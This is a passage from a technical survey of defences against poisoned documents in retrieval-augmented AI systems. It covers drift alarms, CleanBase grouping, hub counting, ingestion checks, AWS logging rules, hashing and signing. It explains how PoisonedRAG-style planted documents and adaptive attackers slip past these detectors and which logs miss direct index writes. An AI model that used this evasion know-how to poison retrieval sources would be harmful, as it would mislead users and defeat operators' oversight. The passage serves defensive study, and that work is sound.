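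The work is a position paper and reports no experiments or measured detection rate. The 80% is an illustration, and the paper does not specify a window or a baseline for it. If the rule were applied to a single answer with five chunks, it would trigger only when at least four came from new or unverified sources. One planted document (20% of the context) would not trigger it, and neither would three (60%). Tickets planted at the invented company also come from a source that has been connected for years, so they count only if the company treats all tickets as unverified. But many ordinary questions are best answered from four or five tickets, and each of those answers would then raise an alert.

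The rule makes more sense as a check on change. If tickets normally supply 60% of the chunks for questions about routers and the share jumps to 95% after a sync, someone should look at the new tickets. The company can calculate PSI for each group of questions, as it does for additions. It can also use each chunk's age as a category to detect a sudden reliance on last week's documents.

### Tests against poisoned documents

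There appears to be no published field evaluation of an embedding-drift alarm against poisoning. Operators may have tested such alarms privately, but the public evidence comes from laboratory work, which mostly tests something other than whether these alarms detect poisoning.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) includes a method it calls semantic drift detection, which measures how far each document lies from the centroid of the collection:

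anomaly score = 1 − cosine similarity between the document's vector and the centroid

Despite its name, this method looks for unusual documents in one version of a collection rather than comparing two versions. The paper describes its detection tests as exploratory and recommends a different defence, a search that combines keywords with embeddings.

The most detailed test is in a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Vectorising Tabular Data for RAG and Vector Database Validation*. Källman and Sjödahl (2026) separately used two collections of documents for SVEA, an assistant for Swedish public-sector staff. One held 16,828 chunks from 86 Swedish government documents, and the other held 5,537 chunks from 692 mostly shorter documents from the national media authority.

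The researchers poisoned each collection with either prompt injections or hate speech. Prompt injections are texts that try to override the model's instructions, and the researchers took theirs from a public dataset. To create the hate speech, they had a language model insert abusive English sentences into genuine Swedish chunks. The government collection received 300 injections or 288 abusive chunks, and the media authority's collection received 92 injections or 83 abusive chunks. In each case, the poison made up between 1% and 2% of the collection.

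Two of the detectors used only the embeddings, after reducing their number of dimensions. HDBSCAN groups vectors into dense clusters and flags those that fit poorly into any of them. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags vectors that end up alone after only a few splits. The alternative was to run two trained classifiers on the text of every chunk, one for injections and another for hate speech. The table gives the share of poisoned chunks that each method flagged, followed by the share of harmless ones.

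| Collection and poison | HDBSCAN | Isolation Forest | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, injections | 39.0% / 36.8% | 22.7% / 21.4% | 64.0% / 1.0% |
| Government, hate speech | 49.6% / 24.6% | 10.1% / 11.1% | 57.3% / 1.0% |
| Media authority, injections | 62.0% / 57.6% | 8.7% / 8.7% | 79.4% / 10.1% |
| Media authority, hate speech | 24.1% / 36.9% | 3.6% / 5.3% | 65.1% / 10.2% |

In most cases the embedding detectors did about as well as picking chunks at random. For injections in the government collection, HDBSCAN caught 117 of the 300 and also flagged about 6,200 harmless chunks. Flagging 36.8% of all chunks at random would have caught about 110. HDBSCAN was clearly better than chance only for hate speech in the government collection. For hate speech in the other collection, it flagged harmless chunks more often than poisoned ones.

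These results are worse than they look, because Källman and Sjödahl tuned the embedding detectors on the same poison they then tried to find. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to new data. A real defender wouldn't know which chunks were poisoned and would probably do no better. The abusive text should also have been easy to spot, since it was hostile English in the middle of formal Swedish. A fluent support ticket with one false instruction would presumably stand out even less.

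The researchers also tried using the embedding detectors as a first stage and sending only the flagged chunks to the classifier. This saved time, but the detectors missed much of the poison, so it never reached the classifier. For injections in the government collection, using HDBSCAN as the first stage cut the time from 35 minutes to 14 but reduced the share caught from 64.0% to 28.3%. The combination did best on hate speech in the same collection. It caught 35.1% of the poison, compared with 57.3% for the classifier alone, but 75% of what it flagged was poisoned, compared with 47% for the classifier alone.

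In a further version, the classifier also read a sample from each cluster, and then the whole cluster if the sample contained poison. The share of poison caught fell slightly in three of the four tests, even though reading more should never reduce it. This suggests that the first stage flagged different chunks from one run to the next, so differences of a few percentage points between the combined methods are probably not meaningful.

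Källman and Sjödahl recommend a combined approach because it saves time. This matters less to an operator who checks documents as they arrive. At the speed of their full scan, which ran on a single graphics card, scanning the invented company's 1,000 weekly additions would take about two minutes. That excludes translation, which they needed because the classifiers did not support Swedish.

The thesis also leaves open whether an alarm for sudden change would work, because it examined only one version of each collection and never compared the embeddings before and after the poison arrived. If 300 injections reached the invented company in one week, they would raise that week's additions by 30%, and a simple count would reveal the increase even if every vector looked ordinary. A handful of poisoned documents would be harder to detect, and the company would have to examine individual texts. A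 classifier helps only with the kind of attack it was trained to recognise, so one trained on injections or hate speech would not help with a polite ticket that recommends the wrong firmware.

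## Finding suspicious documents by their similarity to other documents and to queries

An attacker who wants to fill the top five results for one question may plant five politely worded tickets that a text classifier would miss, but those five will probably resemble each other more than genuine tickets do. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that looks for such groups. The detector needs only the documents and an embedding model, which can differ from the one the search system uses. Because it needs no baseline, it can find poison added before monitoring began.

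### How CleanBase groups documents

CleanBase has three steps:

1. Link each document to the ten documents most similar to it by cosine similarity. Two documents have a link if either is among the other's ten nearest.
2. Take a random half of the links, calculate the mean and standard deviation of their similarity scores, and keep only the links that score above mean + z × standard deviation, with z = 2.5.
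3. Find every group of at least three documents in which each one has a link to all the others, and flag every document in the group.

Suppose the links in the invented company's collection have a mean similarity of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.06, which puts the threshold at 0.85. Five planted tickets that score about 0.9 with each other keep all ten links between them, and CleanBase flags all five. Two legitimate tickets about the same outage might also score 0.9 with each other. CleanBase would not flag a pair, but it would wrongly flag three such tickets.

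The first two steps are both necessary. When Jin and colleagues left out the threshold, the method flagged 99.5% of the harmless documents in the Natural Questions collection, because almost every document belongs to some trio of neighbours. When they left out the nearest-neighbour links and set the threshold from random pairs instead, it flagged about 26% of the harmless documents in FiQA, a collection about finance.

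Because the threshold is relative, even a clean collection will usually have some links above it. If the scores were normally distributed, about 0.6% of links would exceed it. Jin and colleagues support that assumption with the scores of randomly chosen pairs, but the links connect nearest neighbours, so 0.6% is only a rough estimate.

They also prove an upper bound on the false positive rate for a stricter version, in which each document must be among the other's ten nearest. The bound depends on p, the probability that two unrelated documents score above the threshold, which they expect to be below 0.01. One term in it is 9λ × e^λ, where λ is p times the number of planted documents. With 500 planted documents and p = 0.006, that term is about 540, or 54,000%, so the bound doesn't limit the real rate at all. If p were one in a million, the bound for a collection as large as Natural Questions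 would be about 1%. That may be closer to the truth, but someone would have to measure it, so the experiments are better evidence than the bound.

### What the flags mean for an analyst

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase on six public datasets against nine attacks. Its false positive rate, averaged across the datasets, was below 2% for every attack. Five of the attacks plant plain instructions to the language model, and CleanBase missed at most 2% of those documents on average. It missed more of the documents planted by PoisonedRAG, which adds five texts per target question. On average, it missed 5.7% in the black-box version, where the attacker has no access to the search model, and 34.2% in the white-box version, where the attacker has full access.

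Two detectors that read documents one at a time did worse. Meta's PromptGuard flagged 27.9% of harmless documents on average. DataSentinel flagged 0.4% of them but missed 98.4% of the black-box PoisonedRAG documents.

A false positive rate below 2% sounds low, but its meaning depends on the size of the collection. The share of flags that are correct is

precision = poisoned documents flagged ÷ (poisoned documents flagged + harmless documents flagged)

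The table applies this to black-box PoisonedRAG, assuming 500 planted documents (five for each of 100 questions) in every collection.

| Collection | Harmless documents | Harmless documents flagged | Poisoned documents caught, of 500 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 5,183 | 0.1%, about 5 | 500 | 99% |
| ArguAna | 8,674 | 1.1%, about 95 | 470 | 83% |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 0.8%, about 460 | 478 | 51% |
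| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 1.8%, about 48,000 | 452 | 0.9% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 4.0%, about 209,000 | 495 | 0.2% |
| FEVER | 5,416,568 | 3.4%, about 184,000 | 435 | 0.2% |

On Natural Questions, fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. An analyst who spent a minute on each of the 48,000 flagged documents would need about 800 hours, or five months of full-time work, to find the 452 poisoned ones. Reading them in groups would help, but there could still be some 16,000 groups of three. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about a hundred times lower.

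Precision is high for the small collections mainly because poison makes up a much larger share of them. Five hundred poisoned documents are 9% of the poisoned SciFact collection but only 0.02% of Natural Questions.

At the invented company, a rate of 1.9% would produce about 1,900 false flags among 100,000 documents. If an attacker had planted five tickets, the analyst would read nearly 400 harmless documents for each one found. After this first review, the company would only have to check groups that contain a new or edited document. At the same rate, a normal week's 1,000 additions would produce about 19 false flags, so in a week with five planted tickets, about one flag in five would be correct. Jin and colleagues did not test weekly use, and support tickets may well produce more false flags than encyclopedia passages, since tickets from the same outage describe the same fault.

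### Whether removing harmless documents is cheap

A company could delete everything CleanBase flags instead of reading it. On Natural Questions, this cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 88% to 12%, but cut that of the white-box version only from 91% to 73%. Some harmless documents would also be deleted, but Jin and colleagues argue that this rarely matters because large collections contain redundant information.

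They tested this in two ways. First, they asked up to 500 ordinary questions per dataset before and after the cleaning. On average, the search found 53.9% of the relevant documents before and 53.6% after. But they acknowledge that those questions may not depend on the deleted documents.

For the second test, they sampled up to 500 harmless documents that at least one of the three detectors had wrongly flagged, and had a language model write a question for each document that the document answers. After CleanBase's deletions, the search found the source document for 85.0% of the questions on average, down from 93.8%. The score for the final answers fell slightly, from 83.4 to 82.8.

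This is weaker evidence than it looks, because PromptGuard had probably flagged most of the sampled documents on the largest collections. On Natural Questions, deleting the documents PromptGuard flagged reduced the share of sources found from 94.4% to 1.4%. Deleting those CleanBase flagged reduced it only to 92.6%, which suggests that CleanBase had wrongly flagged about nine of the 500 sampled documents. The answer score is also insensitive to missing sources, because it measures how similar two answers are in meaning. It was 83.7 with all the source documents present and still 73.7 with nearly all of them gone, so it can't show much about the effect of losing nine.

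If each of the invented company's 100,000 documents held the only answer to one question, deleting 1,900 of them to protect the one question the attacker targeted would leave 1,900 questions unanswered.

Real support collections fall somewhere in between, but CleanBase tends to delete the wrong documents from them. Suppose the company has eight installation pages, one for each router model, with identical wording except for the voltage. CleanBase would probably flag all eight, even though each voltage appears on only one page. Repeating information may not protect it either. If three nearly identical tickets contain the same fix, CleanBase groups them and deletes all three, so the fix survives only if another document explains it in different enough words. For a collection like this, it would be safer to hold flagged documents back until someone has read them, at least when the group is new.

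### Where the grouping fails

Jin and colleagues also tested attackers who had adapted to the detector. The detector's miss rate averaged 20.3% against an attacker who knew the general method but not its settings, and 96.1% against one who knew the detector and the search system in full.

Adapting the attack to evade CleanBase made it less effective. With no defence in place, the fully informed attack succeeded 38.7% of the time on average, compared with 48.8% for the original, and on Natural Questions the rate fell from 90% to 60%. Jin and colleagues count this as a sign of robustness, and it is a benefit, since fewer users would receive the attacker's answer. But CleanBase itself stopped almost none of the fully informed attacks, which still succeeded 37.3% of the time when it was running. It was more useful against the less informed attacker, whose average success rate it cut from 46.8%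 to 20.0%.

The search system and the detector used the same embedding model in these tests. A company could use a different model for detection and keep its choice private, but the tests don't show whether that would help.

The choice of model also matters when the attacker hasn't adapted. On Natural Questions, CleanBase missed 9.6% of black-box PoisonedRAG documents with its default model, Contriever-msmarco, 41.6% with the related Contriever, and 92.6% with ANCE. On FiQA, it missed none with Contriever and 4.4% with the default, so the best model can differ between collections. The company could compare models by adding groups of harmless, reworded tickets to a copy of its collection and counting how many CleanBase finds with each model.

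CleanBase flags only groups of three or more documents, so it misses groups of one or two. On FiQA, limiting black-box PoisonedRAG to two documents per question reduced its success rate from 42% to 29%, and CleanBase did not reduce it any further. Such a limit may lower the success rate less for attacks that need only one document, such as CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG.

### Counting how often searches return each document

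A single hub document can appear in the results for many unrelated questions. The direct way to find hubs is to run a large sample of queries and count how often each document comes up. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner from Cisco that does this. The scanner draws its queries from the centres of clusters in the collection, randomly chosen documents, and real user queries where the operator has them.

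The scanner then measures how unusual each document's count is. An ordinary z-score would use the mean and standard deviation, but a few extreme hubs can inflate both and so hide themselves. The scanner uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead, usually in the form

robust z = (document's retrieval rate − median rate) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

This formula can break down with a large collection. If the invented company ran 5,000 queries with ten results each, the results would have 50,000 places for 100,000 documents. At least half the documents would never appear, so the median and the MAD could both be zero. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) avoid dividing by zero in a similar score by setting a minimum for the denominator.

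Habler and colleagues add a measure of spread. They sort the queries into clusters and calculate

spread = −(sum of p × ln p) ÷ ln(number of clusters)

where p is the share of a document's appearances that comes from each cluster. The spread is 0 if all the appearances come from one cluster and 1 if they come equally from all of them. A genuine page about firmware should appear mostly for questions about firmware, while a planted hub appears for many subjects.

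In tests on planted hubs, the scanner found 90% of them when allowed to flag 0.2% of the collection, and all of them at 0.4%. For the invented company, 0.4% is 400 documents. If ten of those were planted hubs, the analyst would read 40 documents for each one found, far fewer than CleanBase's flags on Natural Questions would require.

Some of the other 390 would be popular for good reasons. A page on how to restart a router answers many questions, and an operator can't tell it from a planted hub by its count alone. Pathak and Sharma measured this with a check they had set to flag about 1% of ordinary documents. It flagged 1.1% of definitions and overviews, but 86% of the documents already among the most frequently retrieved 1%. They conclude that an operator needs information about a document's source to settle these cases. In the invented collection, the top 1% is 1,000 documents, and customers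 would probably miss those most.

### Checking a document before it enters the index

A weekly scan can leave a hub in place for up to a week, so Pathak and Sharma apply the count to each new document before it enters the index. For every sample query, the system stores the similarity score of the tenth-best result. A new document that beats this score would enter the query's top ten, so the system doesn't need to run any searches to count the queries that would retrieve the document.

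They set the limit using 5,000 ordinary documents. It came to roughly four of the 5,571 sample queries, or about 0.07%. When the attacker could write vectors directly, the check, at a setting chosen in advance, caught every planted hub that was retrieved widely enough to matter. When the attacker had to supply text, it caught an average of 91% over five runs, with a low of 79%. The check made ingesting a document take about 3% longer.

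Habler and colleagues report that scanning one subject at a time found every targeted hub that a scan of the whole collection had missed. Pathak and Sharma tested five embedding models on two collections and found no reliable benefit from separate limits for each subject. They suggest that the difference depends on how isolated a subject is. In most of their data, a document close to many questions on one subject was also close to questions on others, so its overall count was high too. The exception was a small, separate set of biomedical questions, where both kinds of check could miss a hub.

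As that exception illustrates, a check based on sample queries works only for subjects that the sample covers, and customers' questions change over time.

### How many questions the document reaches first

In *Coverage Is Not Redundancy*, Pathak (2026) considers what happens when a new subject appears. Suppose the invented company starts selling mesh routers, and a partner uploads a troubleshooting page that would rank high for nearly every question about them. The page could be malicious or just too general. It passes the check because none of the sample queries mention mesh routers. As customers begin asking about the routers, the system adds some of their questions to its sample and checks the page again.

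Four numbers determine how long this takes:

- t is the number of sample queries that must retrieve a document before the system rejects it.
- c is the number that already retrieve it when it arrives.
- m is the number of questions the system must see before it recognises the new subject and starts adding sample queries.
- r is the most that one added query can raise the count.

The page needs t − c more sample queries that retrieve it. Each addition supplies at most r, so the system needs at least (t − c) ÷ r additions, rounded up. It can add a question only after a customer has asked it, and that customer's search has already returned the page. The m questions that came before the first addition returned it too. Therefore, as long as c is below t,

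exposed queries ≥ m + ceiling((t − c) ÷ r)

where "ceiling" means rounding up to a whole number. With m = 5, t = 14, c = 0 and r = 1, the result is 5 + 14 = 19. At least 19 questions return the page before the system removes it.

Faster computers don't reduce the bound of 19, because the system is waiting for customers to ask questions. Raising r reduces it to 5 + 7 = 12 with r = 2, and to 5 + 4 = 9 with r = 4, since 14 ÷ 4 rounds up to 4. But each customer's question then counts several times towards rejection, which would presumably also make it easier to reject a good page by mistake.

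The title of Pathak's paper refers to a worse mistake, which is to stop adding sample queries as soon as one of them covers the new subject. With t = 14, a single query can never lead to a rejection. In a test on biomedical questions where c was 2, a system that kept adding queries removed the document after 17 exposures, as the formula predicts. A system that stopped after the first query was still returning the document when the run ended at 1,000.

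### The assumptions behind the bound

Pathak states three assumptions: the system rejects a document only when the count reaches t, it can add only questions that users have asked, and each addition raises the count by at most r. The argument also requires that the system recheck documents it has already admitted, and that a question count towards m or raise the count only if the search for that question returned the document.

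The second assumption is the easiest to avoid in practice. The invented company knows when it will launch a product, so its staff could write 20 questions about mesh routers beforehand. If at least 14 of those retrieved the page, the system would reject it on arrival, before any customer saw it. Pathak excludes this possibility to find out what a system can learn from traffic alone. The bound therefore matters most for subjects that nobody foresaw, such as a sudden fault, and when the test questions differ from what customers ask.

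Such surprises may be uncommon. Pathak replayed Wikipedia reading data from before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and found five new subjects that the old sample didn't cover well enough, but found none in six consecutive months of data from 2023. The embedding model also matters. With E5, the old sample queries already retrieved the test documents often enough in all four subjects Pathak tested, so c was at least t and the exposed period never began.

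The bound also applies only while the collection has few good documents on a subject. As the company adds good pages about mesh routers, they outrank the general one. In Pathak's test, once the collection held all the genuine documents on the subject, only 9% of questions still retrieved the hub, and it was retrieved for about five questions in total.

### The test on 8.8 million vectors

Large collections usually use approximate indexes, which are faster than exact search, where a query is compared with every vector, but miss some of the nearest documents. An index's recall is the share of the true nearest documents that it returns. Pathak tested the check on 8.8 million web passages with three kinds of index. HNSW follows links between neighbouring vectors, IVF-Flat searches only some clusters of vectors, and IVF-PQ also compresses the vectors to save memory. The test used a new subject,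 COVID-19 research, and the same values of m, t, c and r that gave 19.

| Index | Recall | Queries for which the index returned the hub | Queries for which exact search would return it | Sample queries added | Runs in which the system rejected the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 1.00 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 24.5 | 100% |
| HNSW | 0.91 | 17.5 | 19.0 | 27.0 | 100% |
| HNSW | 0.64 | 16.5 | 31.5 | 45.5 | 100% |
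| HNSW | 0.47 | 14.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 | 25% |
| IVF-Flat | 0.55 | 15.5 | 26.5 | 36.0 | 100% |
| IVF-Flat | 0.46 | 8.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 | 0% |
| IVF-PQ | 0.31 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 34.5 | 100% |

The first row has 17.5 exposed queries, below the supposed minimum of 19, because other passages competed with the hub and only 72% of the questions returned it. Pathak's more general bound for this case multiplies m by that share, which gives 0.72 × 5 + 14 = 17.6, very close to the measurement. The minimum is 19 only when every question on the new subject returns the document.

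At lower recall, the system needed more sample queries, because the index often failed to return the hub and those queries didn't count. Below a recall of about 0.5, the system often or always failed to reject the hub when it used HNSW or IVF-Flat. This cut-off varied with the index and the embedding model. IVF-PQ still worked at 0.31, probably because its errors were spread evenly across queries, while IVF-Flat failed at a recall as high as 0.78 with another embedding model, GTE.

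Customers see only what the index returns, whereas Pathak treats the exact-search column as the real risk. The worst IVF-Flat setting in the table exposed 8 queries, fewer than exact search did. When the index misses the hub during the check, it also keeps the hub from reaching many customers. The failure is still serious because the hub stays in the index, and exposures keep accumulating after the test, which appears to have covered only about 50 questions.

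The remedy is to count with exact scores for the sample queries while customers' searches continue to use the approximate index. In Pathak's tests, this led to rejection at every setting and brought the exact-search exposure back to 17.5. With 5,000 sample queries, the check took 0.04 milliseconds per document, while adding the document to the index took about 47 milliseconds.

All the evidence for this check at ingestion comes from Pathak and one co-author, and it would be more convincing if another team had repeated the tests.

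### Documents that pass both comparisons

The ingest check looks for one document that many different questions retrieve. If five tickets targeted a single question, few of the sampled questions would retrieve each one, unless the sample happened to include many versions of that question. Pathak and Sharma excluded attacks on single questions and attacks with several cooperating documents from *When Global Gating Is Enough*. Their later paper, *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), tested coordinated groups of individually unremarkable documents. The best check at ingestion caught 4.2% of these attacks at a 1% false positive rate, while a detector that also used data from searches caught all of them.

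CleanBase can find some of those groups, at least when the attacker hasn't adapted to it. Neither CleanBase nor the hub counts can detect a single document aimed at a single question, because it has about as many close neighbours as a legitimate document on the same subject and appears in the results of about as many sample queries.

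## Checking who wrote, what changed and where it came from

A planted ticket can resemble genuine ones in every comparison of vectors and search results. An operator can also monitor how tickets are written by recording which account made each change, what it changed, and who vouched for the new text.

### Elastic's rule for changes to a knowledge base

Elastic, which sells software for searching and monitoring logs, published *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering* (2026), a ready-made alert for companies that use Amazon's Bedrock service. Every five minutes, the alert searches CloudTrail, AWS's log of who called which operation, for eight operations that could alter a collection.

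| Operation | What it does | In the log by default, according to Elastic? |
|---|---|---|
| CreateDataSource | Connects a new source | Yes |
| UpdateDataSource | Changes a source's settings, including its location | Yes |
| DeleteDataSource | Removes a source | Yes |
| UpdateKnowledgeBase | Changes the collection's settings | Yes |
| DeleteKnowledgeBase | Removes the collection | Yes |
| StartIngestionJob | Starts a sync | Yes |
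| IngestKnowledgeBaseDocuments | Adds or changes documents directly in the index | No |
| DeleteKnowledgeBaseDocuments | Deletes documents directly from the index | No |

The rule counts only operations that succeed, so someone who tries to repoint a source without permission doesn't trigger it.

Many of these operations are routine, and an alert for each one would be useless, so the rule alerts only when something is new. Elastic's *New terms rules* explains that a rule of this type takes a value from the latest events, searches for it in a history window, and raises an alert only if the value is absent. According to the rule's description, the value here is the identity, so the alert goes off the first time an identity makes one of these changes within the window. If a thief used a wiki editor's account to repoint the partner source, the company would probably know within minutes.

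Elastic expects false positives from routine maintenance, new content, scheduled syncs, and automated pipelines that create or update sources during a deployment. It advises analysts to check each alert against change tickets and known automation, and says that a company can exempt a workflow that causes too many false alerts. However, the rule would then raise no alert if someone took over that workflow.

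The rule's current settings may not match its description. A copy of the rule file on detection.fyi, updated on 25 September 2026, still describes the trigger as a new identity. But in that copy, Elastic tests for an AWS account ID that has not appeared in the past seven days, and everyone who works in the same AWS account shares that ID. If the copy is accurate, a daily sync would keep the ID in the window, so a new identity could repoint a source without raising an alert. A weekly sync would fall at the edge of the window and could set off the alert every week.

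A company that uses the rule should check which field its version tests. The rule could also test the identity and the operation together, since rules of this type accept up to three fields. The sync role's first change to a source's settings would then raise an alert, even though that role starts a sync every night.

### What the log leaves out

The last two operations in the table let someone change the index without modifying any source. Elastic calls them the primary poisoning vector and warns that CloudTrail treats them as "data events", which are not logged by default. Unless that logging is turned on, the rule covers changes to settings but not documents added or deleted directly.

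AWS's documentation doesn't make clear whether CloudTrail records direct ingestion and deletion by default. *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* lists the Bedrock operations that count as data events, and direct ingestion and deletion are not among them. It describes the remaining operations as management events, which CloudTrail records by default. An operator can check by adding a harmless document directly to the index and looking for the event. If it isn't there, the operator has to turn on data events, for which AWS charges extra, according to AWS's *Logging data events*.

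Direct changes to the index are also easy to miss afterwards. AWS warns that when the source is a storage bucket, these changes don't appear in the bucket and the next sync can overwrite them. Someone who checked only the bucket would find nothing wrong, and the poisoned version might be gone before anyone checked the index.

The rule also covers only calls to Bedrock. If the company keeps its vectors in a separate database, someone with that database's password can change them without calling Bedrock. A companion rule, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Third-Party or External Knowledge Base Associated to Agent*, covers cases where someone bypasses the collection by connecting an AI agent to a knowledge base outside the organisation.

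### When a familiar pipeline carries the bad document

Suppose a customer puts a false instruction in a ticket. An agent closes the ticket, the ticket application saves it, and that night the sync role starts an ingestion job. CloudTrail records the same identity calling the same operation on the same source as the night before. Even a perfectly configured version of Elastic's rule would not raise an alert, because nothing about the event is new.

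The same is true of several other attacks on the invented company. When a partner edits a voltage in an installation guide, the file changes in the bucket and the ordinary sync brings in the new version. A partner account that uploads 1,000 extra files does so before the sync starts, so the rule records one ordinary job. For spikes in volume, Elastic recommends a different kind of rule that sets a threshold on the number of events. The Bedrock rule is best suited to detecting repointed sources and direct writes by an identity that has never made them before.

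To find out which customer wrote the bad ticket, the company needs more detailed logs and information from the ticket application. Writes to files in a storage bucket are data events, so CloudTrail doesn't record them by default either. AWS's *Monitor knowledge bases using CloudWatch Logs* describes a separate log of ingestion jobs, which the operator has to enable. For managed knowledge bases, AWS offers logs that confirm which documents a job ingested. The bucket's log and the ingestion log would both list a program as the writer of every ticket, so only the ticket application can identify the customer who typed the text.

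The company therefore has to carry one identifier, such as the ticket number, from the application through the bucket and the ingestion job to each chunk in the index. This won't identify the first bad ticket, but once an agent finds one, the company can list every other ticket from the same customer account and every chunk made from them.

### What vector databases record

Companies that run their own vector database depend on what that product records. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) compared the documentation of seven products. Pinecone and Weaviate log who accessed the data. Qdrant and Milvus can do so, but not by default, and Chroma doesn't. The pgvector extension uses the logging of the PostgreSQL database it runs in, while FAISS is a software library with no user accounts to log. None of the seven checks whether stored vectors have changed, flags unusual vectors as they arrive, or verifies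 where a vector came from.

The survey covers only built-in controls, not checks that an operator adds. Wanger also has an interest in reporting a gap, because the paper proposes a tool to fill it. The survey dates from May 2026, so operators should check the current documentation for the version they run. AWS's documentation describes a similar pattern for Bedrock, which can log file writes and ingestion in detail, but only if someone turns the logging on.

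Even a complete access log may show only that an account updated document 4,217 on Tuesday. To find out what changed, the company needs its own record of the earlier text.

### How a hash exposes a one-digit edit

The company can make that record by saving a hash of every document. Finding two texts with the same hash is infeasible with a standard function such as SHA-256.

Suppose a partner's guide tells customers to use a 12-volt power supply, and someone changes the 2 to an 8. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) measured how little such edits move an embedding by changing amounts in 100 passages of real US tax guidance. The average cosine similarity between the original and edited versions was 0.9996, which is a distance of about 0.028 for vectors of length 1. If the guide's vector moves by the same amount, the centroid of the 100,000 documents moves by 0.028 ÷ 100,000. The table compares the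 collection before and after the edit, on a day with no other changes.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Partner share of the collection | 5% | 5% |
| PSI by source | Baseline | 0 |
| Centroid shift | Baseline | About 0.0000003 |
| Documents whose hash differs from the saved list | Baseline | 1 |

The list of hashes has to be stored where people who can edit the documents can't change it, or an attacker could replace the hash along with the text. The company also has to decide what to hash. Saving a PDF again can change the file without changing a word, so a hash of the extracted text causes fewer false alarms than a hash of the file. But a text hash wouldn't detect changes to a wiring diagram or to metadata such as the product name, which can determine which searches return the document. Separate hashes of the file, the text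 and the metadata would cover all three.

If staff and partners make 200 honest edits in the same week as an attacker makes one, the company finds 201 changed hashes. It can first match them against the write log, because a changed document with no log entry suggests that someone bypassed the usual route. For the rest, a program can show only the words that differ and put changed numbers at the top. At 30 seconds each, a reviewer could read all 201 in about 100 minutes, and "12" replaced by "18" would be hard to overlook.

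As with a downloaded dataset, a matching hash doesn't show that the original text was true. If the partner's first version had recommended 18 volts, the check would pass every day until an engineer corrected the guide to 12 volts, and would then flag the correction.

### Comparing snapshots before a training run

A snapshot is easier to check when each record in it has an identifier and a hash. Comparing an old snapshot with a new one sorts the records into four groups:

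- added: the identifier is only in the new snapshot
- removed: the identifier is only in the old snapshot
- edited: the identifier is in both, with different hashes
- unchanged: the identifier is in both, with the same hash

Comparing records by identifier can be misleading if a connector assigns new identifiers, which might happen when an attacker repoints the partner source to a copy with ten altered files. Matching the 5,000 records by hash would pair the 4,990 unchanged ones and leave the ten altered files for someone to read.

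This comparison is less useful for the company's monthly fine-tuning job, because each export contains only new tickets and nearly everything in it counts as added. A better approach is to save a hash of each ticket when an agent closes it and compare that with a hash of the exported version. This would detect edits made between closing and export, but not tickets that were false from the start.

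No record should change after the company freezes the snapshot, so the training job can recompute the hashes as its first step and stop if any differ. This would have helped in the incident that Mitiga described, because training can't begin until the check passes, even when the write itself starts the job. The check works only if approving a new list of hashes requires different permissions from writing the data. The company should also record which snapshot each job is supposed to read, since someone could point the job at another bucket. AWS says its GuardDuty service can detect, for example, a change to the training-data bucket by a user who has logged in from a new location.

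The company can hash the list of hashes and save the result with the finished model. If an agent finds a poisoned ticket months later, the saved lists show which models trained on it.

Old snapshots also make recovery possible. After an unauthorised change, Elastic advises suspending the affected knowledge base and restoring it to a known-good state. This requires a saved copy and some idea of when the poisoning began. If a bad ticket arrived three weeks ago, every snapshot taken since then contains it.

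### Signing documents and vectors

A signer computes a digital signature from a document's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signer approved exactly that text. An attestation is a signed statement of this kind, often with details such as the source and date.

Wanger's proposed tool, VectorPin, signs a hash of the source text, a hash of its vector and the name of the embedding model together. Wanger designed it to stop insiders from hiding stolen data inside vectors, but it would also block some poisoning. A hub vector that an attacker wrote straight into the index would have no valid signature, and the retrieval service could refuse to pass its text to the language model. A nightly job could also recheck every stored vector.

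The vector's hash covers its exact numbers, so if the company's index stores only compressed vectors, the company would have to keep the originals too. Wanger also acknowledges that VectorPin accepts documents altered before embedding, malicious vectors signed by the company's own pipeline, and anything signed with a stolen key.

The ticket application could sign every ticket to prove that the text came through the application, but a dishonest customer's ticket would get the same valid signature as an honest customer's.

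### RAGShield

RAGShield, Patil's proposed defence for government RAG systems, tries to deal with signed falsehoods by checking a document's content as well as its signature. In the first version, from April 2026, a document needs a valid attestation to enter the collection. The system then assigns it a trust tier based on its source and checks whether it contradicts documents already in the collection.

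| Condition in the first version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Five tiers of attack | 0% |
| In-place replacement of an existing document | 17.5% |
| 5% of the baseline already poisoned | 5.7% |
| 10% of the baseline already poisoned | 12.9% |

In-place replacement succeeded more often because the new document came from a trusted insider and was almost the same as the old one, with an average embedding similarity of 0.9964. Patil proposes pinning hashes to detect changes to approved documents. That would expose the replacement, but it would also flag every authorised update.

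The pre-poisoned results arise because a contradiction check uses the existing collection as its standard of truth, so a new falsehood passes more easily if it matches an old one. At the invented company, 5% of the collection would be 5,000 documents, but an attacker would need far fewer. If only two documents mention a router's voltage and the attacker has already changed it in both, a third document with the same false voltage won't contradict them.

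The 0% result is weaker than it looks. The test collection had only 500 passages, and a larger one would probably contain more contradictions between legitimate documents, such as old and new firmware instructions. The signatures were simulated, so the test didn't cover stolen keys or mistakes in managing them. The system is designed to reject unsigned documents, so any attack without a valid signature was bound to fail. Patil also simulated the competing defences, so the comparison is a poor guide to how the real ones would perform.

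### Checking the numbers themselves

A revised version of the paper uses real signatures and concentrates on insiders who change numbers. Patil argues that the embedding can't reveal such changes, and offers a proof. If a model averages the vectors of n tokens to represent a passage, and a changed number takes up t of them, then

movement of the embedding ≤ (t ÷ n) × B

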